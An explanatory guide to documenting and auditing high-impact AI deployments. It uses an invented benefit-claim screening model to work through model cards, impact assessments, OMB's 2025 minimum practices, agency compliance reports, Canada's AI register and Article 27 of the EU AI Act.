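# Deployment documentation for high-impact AI: what to record, and how to test whether it shows control

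## What deployment documents are and what counts as evidence of control

Deployment documentation is the written record of a deployed AI model's purpose, performance, risks and safeguards. It matters most for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Examples include models that help decide who gets a benefit, a job interview or a hospital bed, and models that direct police patrols. In its April 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs federal agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to AI "that could have significant impacts when deployed".

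*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article on that memorandum and its 2024 predecessor, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for tools that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures. The term fits deployment documents well. A principle such as "humans stay in charge" doesn't change daily work until someone writes down which humans are in charge and what powers they have. But an agency can also write that its staff check the model's output when no one does, so the subject includes both what to record and how to find out whether the record is true.

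### A model that screens benefit claims

In an invented example, a public agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a week and screens them with a model bought from a supplier. The model clears about 9,000 for payment and flags about 1,000. A flagged claim waits, unpaid, until a caseworker decides to pay it, refuse it or ask for more papers. The model is high-impact even though it never refuses a claim, because a flag delays money that some households need that week, and because a busy caseworker may rely on the flag when deciding.

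The supplier here is the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and the agency is the deployer, which uses it on real cases. The supplier knows what data went into the model and how it performed in tests, while the agency knows how many caseworkers are on shift, what a late payment does to a claimant, and who answers the phone when the model goes down. Neither could write the whole file alone, which is one reason there are several documents.

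| Document | Who writes it | When | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The supplier's developers | At the release of each model version | Technical staff who choose a model or build on it |
| System card | The supplier | At the release of the product and at major changes | The agency's buyers, security staff and risk staff |
| Impact assessment | The agency | Before the first real claim, with later updates | Officials who decide whether to go ahead, regulators, groups that speak for claimants |
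| Delivery record | The agency, with figures from the supplier | Complete on the day the model goes live, current until it retires | Staff who run the service, and anyone who later checks it |

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a one-to-two-page record, called a model card, with each trained model. The proposal was a response to a series of biased systems, including face recognition, whose faults were discovered only after people were using them. The card's nine sections include intended use, out-of-scope uses, and test results for separate groups of people.

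The proposal names seven kinds of reader, from machine learning engineers to the people whom a model affects, who might use a card "to pursue remedies". But none of the nine sections covers appeals, who may overrule the model, or what happens when it fails. A developer could hardly fill in such sections, since the answers depend on the buyer. Many developers also write much less than the format asks for. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports incomplete documentation for over half of the repositories on Hugging Face, a public hub for models.

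Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, compare a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without wheels and steering, and a system card to a description of the whole car. They credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from the whole system and not from the model alone. In the benefits case, for example, the product flags any claim that scores above a cut-off set in the surrounding software. An engineer could double the number of households waiting for money by moving that cut-off, without changing the model.

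The name "system card" covers different kinds of documents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards report capability and safety tests of their newest models. Meta wrote its 22 cards for ordinary users of Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft puts similar information in its Transparency Notes. An agency that asks its supplier for a system card should probably list the contents it wants.

If the supplier built its product on another company's general-purpose model, it also needs documentation from that company. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, covers this earlier handover. For specialised models with open weights, the coalition's minimum practice is only that documentation follow prevailing industry standards. It recommends, as an addition to that minimum, details of intended uses, limitations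 and ways to reduce risk. The coalition adds that it remains important for downstream companies to evaluate the risks of a specific use.

An impact assessment records whom a system may affect, how badly, and what will limit the harm. The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act kept its version, the fundamental rights impact assessment, according to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi worries that organisations might assess only data protection risks, because the final text lets them cross-refer to a data protection assessment. That would be a serious loss for a benefits model, because the assessment could miss harms such as a family being unable to pay its rent. Duties for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick.

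### The seven parts of a delivery record

"Delivery record" is a descriptive name, not a legal one. It means the file that accompanies a model into service, and it has seven parts, shown here with the sort of entry the benefits agency might write:

1. Purpose: to sort incoming claims into those the agency can pay at once and those a caseworker should look at.
2. Prohibited uses: for instance, refusing a claim on the strength of a flag alone, or reusing the scores to pick people for fraud investigation.
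3. Errors by group, with their uncertainty: how often the model wrongly flags claims from disabled people, say, compared with everyone else, and how firm that comparison is given the number of test cases.
4. Fallbacks: how the agency gets through 10,000 claims in a week without the model.
5. Appeals: how a claimant challenges a decision, who answers, and by when.
6. Stop conditions: measurable events, which the agency fixes in advance, that oblige a named person or program to suspend the model.
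7. Retirement plan: how the model leaves service, and what becomes of its data and of the claims still in its queue.

The entries on purpose, prohibited uses and errors overlap with a model card. The supplier can draft them, but the agency then has to redo them for its own claimants. The entries on fallbacks, appeals, stop conditions and retirement describe what the agency will do, so checking them requires testing the organisation rather than running the model on test data.

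### Control, and how auditors test for it

The agency needs this paperwork to support control, which is the practical ability to notice that a system is doing harm, stop or correct it in time, and remedy the harm. Any one of these can fail while the others work. Suppose a software update makes the model wrongly flag an extra 200 claims a week. If the agency notices after eight weeks, 1,600 households have already waited for money it owed them. If it notices on the second day but nobody on duty has the authority to suspend the model, the wrong flags continue. If it suspends the model at once but doesn't clear the wrongly flagged claims, those households keep waiting.

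Auditors use "control" more narrowly, to mean a single procedure, such as a second signature on a large payment. "Safeguard" is a plainer word for this. Auditors have long worked on the difference between a safeguard that exists on paper and one that works. The main US text is *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditors who check a company's internal control over its financial reporting.

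Under this standard, an auditor tests a control's design and operation separately. The design is effective if the control would meet its objective, assuming that people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. The auditor checks that assumption when testing operation, which is effective if the control runs as designed and the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence.

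The caseworker's power to release a flagged claim could fail in design or in operation, and the delivery record would read the same in both cases. If the screen shows the flag but neither the reason for it nor the claimant's papers, the design is at fault, because even a caseworker who follows the procedure perfectly will miss most wrong flags. If the screen shows everything but managers have let it be known that anyone who releases many claims will have to explain themselves, the design is sound but the operation fails, because the caseworker has the authority only on paper.

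The PCAOB also ranks auditors' tests by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance of the control. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. When an agency describes its own safeguards in a deployment document, the description is in effect a written answer to an inquiry. A log of decisions overruled last month is better evidence, because the safeguard produced it while operating.

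*SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to assessing security and privacy controls, has a similar scheme. Its glossary lists three assessment methods: examine, interview and test. Examining means checking, inspecting, observing or analysing something, which includes both reading documents and watching a caseworker at work. Interviewing means holding discussions with people in the organisation, which may only help the assessor find evidence. Testing means exercising the thing being assessed "under specified conditions to compare actual with expected behavior".

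When NIST released the draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it said that control assessments are meant to establish whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome", and warned that they "are not about checklists" or paperwork to get through an audit. The same three-part question defines the assessment step of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, whose expected results include remedial action on deficient controls. Remedial action there means repairing the safeguard. It does not extend to the claimant whose money came late, so the last part of control, putting right what the system did, has to come from elsewhere.

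There is some reason to be cautious about borrowing from either field. PCAOB wrote for company accounts and NIST for information systems, where the right answer is often fairly clear. Whether a caseworker should have released a particular claim can be a matter of judgement, and "the desired outcome" is harder to measure when competent people would disagree about it.

### Four grades of evidence

Adding the bare written claim as the lowest grade to NIST's three-part question gives four grades of evidence for a safeguard. The safeguard may be stated in a document, in place in the live system, tested under realistic conditions, or shown to work by its outcomes. Morgan (2026) makes a related proposal for AI governance, that organisations verify controls by artefacts rather than declarations, but only as a concept without a trial. The claim "a caseworker can overrule the model", which the benefits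 agency might well put in its delivery record, illustrates the four grades.

For the safeguard to count as stated, the sentence has to be in the current, approved version of the record and be precise enough that it could be proved false. The present wording is barely precise enough, because it leaves out which caseworkers and claims it covers and whose agreement is needed. A better version would be "Any caseworker may release a flagged claim without a second signature, and the claim goes into the next day's payment run." This lets a reader judge the design, but it is not evidence that anyone has built it.

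To see that the control is in place, someone has to look at the live system, not a training copy. They check that the release button is on the screen, that ordinary caseworker accounts have permission to use it, and that a claim released by a caseworker reaches the payment file without an overnight job flagging it again. Auditors would do this with what the PCAOB calls a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the final records, using the same documents and technology as the staff. For the agency, that means following one flagged claim until the payment reaches the bank.

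To test this safeguard, the agency could prepare 50 realistic claims that the model flags but experienced staff agree are sound, and mix them into the ordinary queues on an ordinary day without telling the caseworkers which they are. It then counts how many the caseworkers release and how long each takes to reach the payment stage. If they release 20 of the 50, the button works, but the safeguard fails to correct most of the model's mistakes. Ordinary conditions matter because a caseworker with one claim and an observer in the room will do better than the same person with 60 claims to finish by five o'clock.

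Outcomes are measured on real claims, where the overrule rate alone is misleading. Suppose caseworkers release 20 of the week's 1,000 flagged claims, an overrule rate of 2%. That could mean that the model is nearly always right, or that caseworkers nearly always go along with it. To tell which, independent staff have to recheck a random sample of the 980 flags that caseworkers upheld. If they recheck 200 and find 2 wrong, that scales up to about 10 wrong flags among the 980. Assuming that the 20 releases were correct, caseworkers caught 20 of about 30 wrong flags, or two thirds. If the recheck instead finds 30 wrong, that scales up to 147, so caseworkers caught only 20 of 167, or about an eighth, even though the overrule rate is still 2%.

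Good outcomes cannot always replace a test. The PCAOB judges a deficiency's severity by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error, not by whether one has already happened. A stop condition may never have fired because the situation it covers has not arisen. For safeguards that an agency hopes never to use, a realistic test may be the best evidence available.

The PCAOB accepts that showing a control does not work generally takes less evidence than showing that it does. A control can still count as effective without working perfectly every time, so one caseworker missing one wrong flag does not make the safeguard ineffective. But if no caseworker's account can release anything one morning, that is enough to show that the safeguard was not working that day, regardless of what was recorded.

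Evidence also becomes less useful with age. PCAOB gives more weight to tests that cover a longer period and to tests closer to the date that the auditor's opinion covers. If a supplier's update changes the caseworker's screen, last spring's test no longer applies, and the agency has only a stated safeguard until someone checks the new screen. Repeating every test after every update would be expensive, but PCAOB asks for more evidence only as the risk that a control fails, and the damage if it does, increase. The agency can reasonably show only that its address for general enquiries is "in place", but it needs test results and outcomes for the power to overrule, which affects about 1,000 households a week.

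## Carrying out an impact assessment: what the rules ask and what agencies have done

The benefits agency has to finish its impact assessment before the model handles a real claim. For US federal agencies, OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 specifies what the assessment must contain. The memorandum sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The steps below are roughly in the order the benefits agency would take them if it were a US federal agency.

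### Deciding whether the use is high-impact

The agency first has to decide whether the rules apply. OMB gives a general definition of high-impact AI and lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include deciding on applications for federal benefits, screening applicants for federal jobs, diagnosing patients and forecasting crime. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition has to tell the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency has to publish a summary of that determination with its justification. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the determination at any time.

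OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a listed process without being high-impact if its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision. The benefits agency's flag delays the payment by itself, which weakens any argument that this exception applies because a caseworker decides every flagged claim. The argument would be stronger for a tool that drafts the letter after a caseworker has decided.

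Privacy assessments start with a similar threshold question. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025, and two of them criticised this step. One said that an assessor who doesn't understand the process can fill in the preliminary form wrongly, making a full assessment seem unnecessary. The other warned that broad yes-or-no questions, such as whether a project uses personal data, make it easy to answer no, and preferred specific questions about data such as names and biometrics. The benefits agency could follow this advice by asking "What happens to a claim in the first day after the model flags it?" instead of "Does the model make decisions about people?"

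### Describing the purpose, the data and the harms

OMB wants the assessment to support the purpose and expected benefit with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and to compare them with how the agency works now. The choice of metric can hide harm. Suppose every claim used to take four days. With the model, 9,000 claims take one day and the 1,000 flagged claims take 15. The average falls from 4 days to 2.4, but a tenth of households wait almost four times as long as before. An assessment that gives only the average would be accurate but miss the main harm. The required summary of costs and savings would miss it too, because it will look good whether or not those households wait longer.

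The part on data has to summarise the data used in the model's design, training, testing and operation, and explain why it suits the purpose. Where applicable, it also describes what the data contains about groups that discrimination law protects. Only the supplier knows much of this. When an agency has no access to the code, model or data, OMB requires it to test another way, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results. The benefits agency should probably prefer the first method, because its own staff then see every answer. If it gives the vendor test claims, it should withhold the correct answers. OMB separately encourages agencies to check that vendors don't use the test data to train their systems.

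OMB also requires agencies to document potential impacts on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the impacts of both using and not using AI. Comparing use with non-use is fair, since slow manual processing hurts claimants too. But a family that misses a rent payment because of a wrong flag hasn't obviously lost any privacy or civil liberty, so an agency that follows the wording closely could leave out the most likely harm. OMB describes its list as a minimum, so the agency can add to it.

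The obvious way to find such harms is to ask claimants, but assessors rarely do. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed this with Wairimu and colleagues, eleven said that the people whose data was at stake rarely or never took part in an assessment, and five said that they were involved. Reasons for leaving them out included expense, confidentiality and clients who saw no point in consulting them. Assessors who did consult people used surveys, questionnaires and focus groups. The benefits agency might not need anything so elaborate, because it would probably learn about the rent problem by talking to a debt advice charity for an hour.

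### Mitigations and the words that weaken them

The agency then describes what it plans to do about the negative impacts it expects. Most of the usual measures are also separate minimum practices in the memorandum, and several of those are qualified. Agencies must provide a fail-safe "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". They must give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". OMB requires testing and human review for adverse impacts "where feasible", and a feedback channel "where appropriate".

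There are good reasons for some of these qualifiers. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm and can't wait for a person to approve it. But the qualifiers also let an agency drop a safeguard without much explanation. The benefits agency might write that an appeal against a flag isn't appropriate because a flag isn't a refusal. That would leave about 1,000 households a week with no way to challenge the wait. It also fits badly with the rest of OMB's sentence, which covers appeals against "any negative impacts", not only refusals.

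An agency that relies on a qualifier should at least record who judged the safeguard impracticable, why, and what takes its place. The memorandum requires a written justification for formal waivers but not for this kind of judgement, so a later reader may be unable to tell whether an agency rejected a fail-safe or forgot to consider one.

A planned mitigation also counts only as "stated" on the four grades of evidence. Half of the interviewees in the privacy study described difficulty assessing risks and carrying out mitigations, and some of them said that follow-up was often lacking. One described projects that went ahead while staff were still working on the mitigations. The organisation documented the remaining risk and accepted it for a period. That may be defensible for a small risk. In the benefits case, the agency would also need to set a date for finishing the work or suspending the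 model, because otherwise the temporary risk can easily become permanent.

### Independent review, a signature and a date

OMB then requires someone else in the agency, "who has not been involved in the development", to review the assessment. The reviewer identifies concerns and gaps, and the agency must include any comments in the assessment and share them with the person who accepts the risk. The memorandum gives the reviewer no power to block the launch, but the comments leave a record that the official who signs was told about any problems the reviewer raised.

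The wording leaves a gap for models that an agency buys. Nobody at the benefits agency helped to develop the model, so on a literal reading the manager who chose the supplier could serve as the independent reviewer. It would be more sensible to also exclude anyone who selected the product or will run the service. Even then, the reviewer may work for the same director as the people under review, so the agency could borrow someone from another department.

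The individual who accepts the risk must also sign the assessment. OMB wants agencies to give the power to accept risk to trained officials at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages them to choose people who are accountable for the work's outcome. At the benefits agency, that would probably be the head of claims. There is a good case for this choice, since the head of claims knows what a late payment does to a household and can change staffing or stop the model. But the head of claims also benefits from a faster service, and may already have promised one to ministers or the press.

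A signed acceptance of risk means more when it states the risk in numbers. Signing "I accept the residual risks described in this document" commits the signatory to very little. If the statement instead specifies that the agency expects to delay up to 170 sound claims a week by as much as 15 days, the head of claims has to decide whether that is tolerable, and anyone can later compare those figures with the actual delays.

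Finally, the agency schedules the reassessment. OMB requires reassessment periodically and after any significant modification, which includes a change in the conditions of use that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. So if the benefits agency halves the number of caseworkers who check flags, it has to reassess the system even if the model hasn't changed. In privacy work, the usual interval seems to be a year. Six of the 26 interviewees said reviews after completion don't happen, and another said clients tend to forget about an assessment once they have it.

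### Waivers, pilots and the order to stop

An agency can waive a minimum practice if its Chief AI Officer determines in writing, based on a risk assessment of the particular system, that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking one. The agency also publishes a summary.

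OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. The memorandum doesn't specify a maximum size or length. If the benefits agency ran the model at one regional office for six months, it could perhaps call this a pilot, and claimants there would have weaker protection during the period when the agency knew least about the model.

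OMB allowed 365 days for everything else. By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document the minimum practices for every high-impact use and "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a use didn't comply. This requirement is much firmer than the language on appeals or fail-safes. But enforcement relies mostly on what agencies report. They must be prepared to show OMB their documentation in periodic reviews, in the annual inventory of AI uses, or on request. OMB says the memorandum doesn't create rights for the public, so a claimant probably couldn't use it to make an agency switch a model off. The intelligence agencies are exempt from these practices.

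### What agencies had done by the deadline

FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The table gives the main results from its April 2026 article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some of these agencies may have filled gaps since.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
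| Labor | Reported all practices in place; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails; its inventory showed monitoring protocols in progress and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot; gave no information on an appeal process for the other two |
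| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use; its inventory gave no risk levels |
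| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not answer FedScoop |

Veterans Affairs did the most visible work, including on AI that helps review colonoscopy and breast examination results. Its 90 completed entries show that someone at the department had to answer the questions for each use, but a reader would need the assessments behind a few of them to find out whether the answers are right. Checking matters because an agency's accounts can conflict. A NASA spokesperson described the guardrails as in place while the agency's inventory listed two of them as unfinished.

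The missing inventories matter most at Homeland Security, where agents use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people and confirm their identity by biometric matching. The department had been working at limited capacity during a partial government shutdown of more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, since people knew the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024, because much of the earlier memorandum carried over into the new one.

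FedScoop found few waivers. The Department of Energy had one, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department didn't classify that tool as high-impact, so it may not have needed the waiver. The low number of waivers could mean that agencies comply, but an agency has little reason to use the waiver procedure if it can reclassify the use instead.

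### Telling a correction from an escape

When an agency changes a use from high-impact to not high-impact, the minimum practices are no longer compulsory for that use. This saves unnecessary work if the original label was wrong. But an agency that is close to a deadline and hasn't finished the paperwork also has a motive to relabel a use that really is high-impact, which would remove its duties without making anyone safer.

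The Energy reclassifications may be corrections. Copilot is a general office assistant, and a researcher who uses it to summarise a meeting isn't basing a decision about anyone's rights on it. But if a manager at the same laboratory used it to rank job applicants, that use would be high-impact however the product is listed in the inventory. EPA's records system is harder to judge from outside. EPA told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its uses, and the Department of Energy didn't respond.

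An agency's dated, written reasoning is the easiest evidence to get for telling an honest correction from a change made to avoid the deadline. An agency that made a correction should be able to point to a fact it had got wrong or something in the use that has changed, and the reasoning should not first appear in the week when staff realised they would miss the deadline. Another sign is whether the agency ever moves a use upward. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, so a long run of downward changes would be suspicious, but the three that FedScoop reports at Energy and EPA are too few to show a pattern.

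Testing how the output affects staff decisions gives better evidence. Suppose the benefits agency wants to reclassify its model because it says caseworkers decide claims independently. It could take 400 flagged claims, show caseworkers the flag on a random half, and hide it on the rest. If caseworkers refuse 40 of the 200 claims with a visible flag and 38 of the 200 without one, the flag makes little difference to refusals. If they refuse 60 and 20, the flag accounts for about two thirds of the refusals in the first group, which is strong evidence that it is a principal basis for them. Even the first result wouldn't justify reclassification here, because the flag would still delay payment of every flagged claim.

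A similar check applies to the four uses that Veterans Affairs moved out of deployment. If staff really stopped using them, the order to discontinue worked as intended. Comparing usage records from before and after the change would show whether they stopped, and would take an afternoon.

### Canada's scored assessment and its public register

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments that deploy automated decision systems to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This is a questionnaire whose score determines an impact level, which in turn determines the department's duties. Because the duties are graded, one wrong answer about the benefits model might lower them by a step, whereas a wrong label in the US scheme removes them all. But a score looks objective even when the answers behind it are generous, and an official who wants a lower level can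 understate the risk slightly in several answers instead of defending one large claim.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) has evidence on how often departments complete and publish the assessment. It studies the federal AI register that Canada released in November 2025, which lists 409 systems from 42 organisations. The researchers counted what the entries contained and coded the descriptions of all the systems using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms, which covers human discretion and bureaucratic process as well as the technology. One author did the initial coding and the team settled disagreements by discussion, but they didn't measure agreement between independent coders. The study covers only what the register discloses, so it can't show how well any system works.

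Few entries in the register showed a completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Das and colleagues also cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. Neither count measures compliance with the directive, because the directive applies to automated decision systems, while the register includes many chatbots and drafting tools, and about 86% of its systems are for government employees rather than the public. Some departments may also have completed assessments without publishing them.

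But a system for employees can still affect the public a great deal. Border officers have a tool called Fuzzy Search, which flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing on how officers review the tool's flags. Das and colleagues found similar gaps throughout the register. Entries rarely described how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise failures, many didn't mention uncertainty, and nearly a quarter didn't specify the system's data. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used to process visa applications, didn't appear under that name.

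Das and colleagues conclude that such registers risk turning accountability into "a performative compliance exercise". That seems too strong a verdict on the register itself, which let outsiders count systems and notice what was missing, but it is a reasonable warning about the format. If the form has no field for who reviews a flag and how, departments will mostly omit this information. The benefits agency could fill in every field of such a form without mentioning its caseworkers.

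### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU's counterpart is the fundamental rights impact assessment. *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems to carry one out before deploying a high-risk system. According to Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, the article exists because the European Parliament pressed for it. Mantelero describes the Act as primarily a product safety law with limited attention to fundamental rights, and calls the design of methods for assessing risks to those rights the "elephant in the room".

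*Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) sets out the information a deployer needs under Article 27. The deployer describes the processes in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the categories of people and groups the use may affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It also describes human oversight and what it will do if a risk materialises. This list is better than OMB's at making an agency think about particular people. Recording the frequency of use helps an agency see, for example, that a household receiving a monthly benefit goes through the screening once, while someone with irregular work who reapplies every few weeks might go through it 15 times a year and face a far higher chance of at least one wrong flag. But Article 27 doesn't require an independent reviewer or a signature, as OMB does, so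 a European agency that wants a named person to answer for the risk has to add that itself.

Many deployers will already have a data protection impact assessment, which EU data protection law requires for high-risk processing of personal data. Pandit and Rintamäki found that such an assessment is necessary for 22 of the 25 high-risk conditions in the Act's Annex III and may be necessary for the other three. Under the Act's 2024 text, the rights assessment was to complement the data protection one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with one that lets deployers cross-refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy parts of it. The regulation also requires the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, to allow for this in its template questionnaire where relevant. It made no other changes to Article 27, so the rules on who must assess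 and what they must cover are the same.

The new wording permits a cross-reference only where the data protection assessment already meets the obligation in question. Read strictly, this rules out the shortcut EDRi fears, but agencies may read it more loosely.

The amending regulation had more effect on the timetable. It delayed the rules for Annex III systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law to 2 August 2028. The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

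Critics attacked the delay from opposite sides. ECNL, a group that works on civic freedoms, opposed it in *AI Omnibus* and predicted that providers would rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date. Providers have an incentive to do this because a grace period exempts systems of a type already on the market when the rules start, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 Act ends that exemption in August 2030. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act is overregulation and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. For claimants, the delay means that data protection law remains the main source of compulsory assessments until December 2027.

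### Whether assessments change anything

The main arguments for impact assessments are that they can find problems while these are easier to fix and that they make an official responsible for the risk. An agency that asks in the design phase how long flagged households will wait can still hire caseworkers, change the cut-off or pay part of each flagged claim at once. All of these are harder after launch. An official who has to sign for the risk also has a personal reason to read the document. Nearly all the professionals whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed saw benefits in their privacy assessments. Eleven mentioned compliance and governance, and eight said that the work made the organisation's activities visible. One of them explained that management finds out what is actually happening inside a large organisation.

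The same people described how the benefits get lost. Several said assessments mostly happen as an afterthought, when the project is difficult to change. Many complained that organisations look at risks to themselves rather than to the people whose data they hold, or don't see the value of assessments. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit criterion for a good assessment, and one of those twelve said it is very hard to know how accurate the answers are without testing. Some had seen light assessments that came close to box-ticking.

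These interviews concern privacy assessments, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and those participants' contacts, so the proportions may not hold for assessors in general. Only five of the 26 interviewees had carried out the newer fundamental rights assessment by spring 2025. Some expected to save effort by building these assessments on data protection assessments, while one spoke of "assessment fatigue". Another doubted that a deployer could do much about risks in a system built by a more powerful provider. The benefits agency would have the same problem if its supplier refused to adjust the model.

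Neither the interviews nor the Canadian study measured whether assessments reduce harm. Comparing agencies with and without them would be difficult because careful agencies are probably more likely to do them well. A single agency can collect more modest evidence by keeping dated drafts and a list of what the assessment changed. For the benefits model, the list might record that the agency raised the cut-off after reviewing test results, or hired four more caseworkers before launch because the first draft showed a 15-day wait. If the list is empty, the assessment probably came too late or nobody with the power to change the design read it, though the design may have been very good from the start.

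## Stating the purpose, the prohibited uses and the known limits

After the benefits agency finishes its impact assessment, it knows what it wants the model to do and which harms worry it most. The delivery record has to state both as claims that someone can later check.

### A purpose that someone can check

Suppose the first draft, which the agency copied from the supplier's brochure, gives the purpose as "to support caseworkers in processing claims efficiently and fairly". It is hard to think of anything the agency could do with the model that would clearly breach this sentence. It is also misleading, because no caseworker sees the 9,000 claims a week that the model clears. A better version might be:

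> Version 4.2 of the model scores new housing benefit claims that adults submit online. The agency pays claims that score below 0.70 in the next payment run. Claims that score 0.70 or more wait for a caseworker in the claims team, who decides them from the claimant's papers. The agency may pay a claim on the basis of its score alone, but no one may refuse, reduce or end a claim, or investigate the claimant, on that basis.

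This version is longer, but each part of it can be wrong in a way that leaves a trace.

| Part of the purpose | What the record states | What would reveal a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Pay a new claim at once or hold it | Scores for anything else, such as reviews of existing awards |
| Population | Adults who claim housing benefit online | Scored claims that began as paper forms |
| User | Caseworkers in the claims team | Other accounts with access to scores |
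| Version and cut-off | 4.2 and 0.70 | Different values in the live settings |
| Authority of the output | May settle a payment, not a refusal | Refusals without a caseworker's decision |

Suppose staff start typing paper forms into the online system to clear a backlog, and 600 of the week's 10,000 claims arrive this way. The agency is then using the model outside its stated purpose for 6% of claims. The model may handle them well, but the supplier tested it only on online claims, and people who claim on paper may differ from those who claim online in ways that affect the score. Under the original wording, nobody would have had a reason to count the paper claims.

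A precise purpose goes out of date quickly, which is its main disadvantage. The agency has to amend the record when the supplier releases version 4.3, or when a manager moves the cut-off to 0.65. This is tedious, but it makes someone ask whether the earlier tests still apply. A small program that compares the recorded version and cut-off with the live settings every night would catch most changes that people forget to report.

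### Prohibitions and what enforces them

The rule "Staff must not misuse the model's output" has the same problem as the vague purpose, because a caseworker can't tell from it what to avoid and an auditor can't tell what to look for. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a stricter format, designed for AI agents that carry out actions themselves. Each rule is a machine-readable entry that specifies the actor, the action, its target, the condition and the effect, which must be "allow", "deny" or "require escalation". A rule can also list the evidence the system must record. Any exception needs an approver, a justification and a time limit.

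In this format, a rule for the benefits agency might deny any caseworker the action of refusing a flagged claim, under the condition that the caseworker hasn't opened the claimant's papers or hasn't recorded a reason other than the flag. The delivery record would say, "No caseworker may refuse a flagged claim without opening the claimant's papers and recording a reason other than the flag." A breach would appear in the audit log as a refusal with no opened papers or no recorded reason other than the flag.

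Mavračić also describes a program that checks whether a policy card is complete and consistent, for example whether its dates are in order and whether the system monitors the evidence that the rules require. This would catch drafting mistakes, but a card could pass every check even if nobody had connected it to the software that caseworkers use. The rule would then still be only "stated" on the four grades of evidence.

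For this reason, the record should say what enforces each prohibition, even when the answer is nothing.

| Prohibition | What enforces it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No caseworker may refuse a flagged claim without opening the papers and recording a reason other than the flag | Software limit: the refuse button stays inactive until the caseworker has done both | A caseworker can open the papers for four seconds and type "see file" |
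| Fraud investigators may not use scores or flags to choose whom to investigate | Access rights: investigators' accounts can't open scores or flags | A caseworker can email a list, and an investigator who can see payment dates can guess which claims the model flagged |
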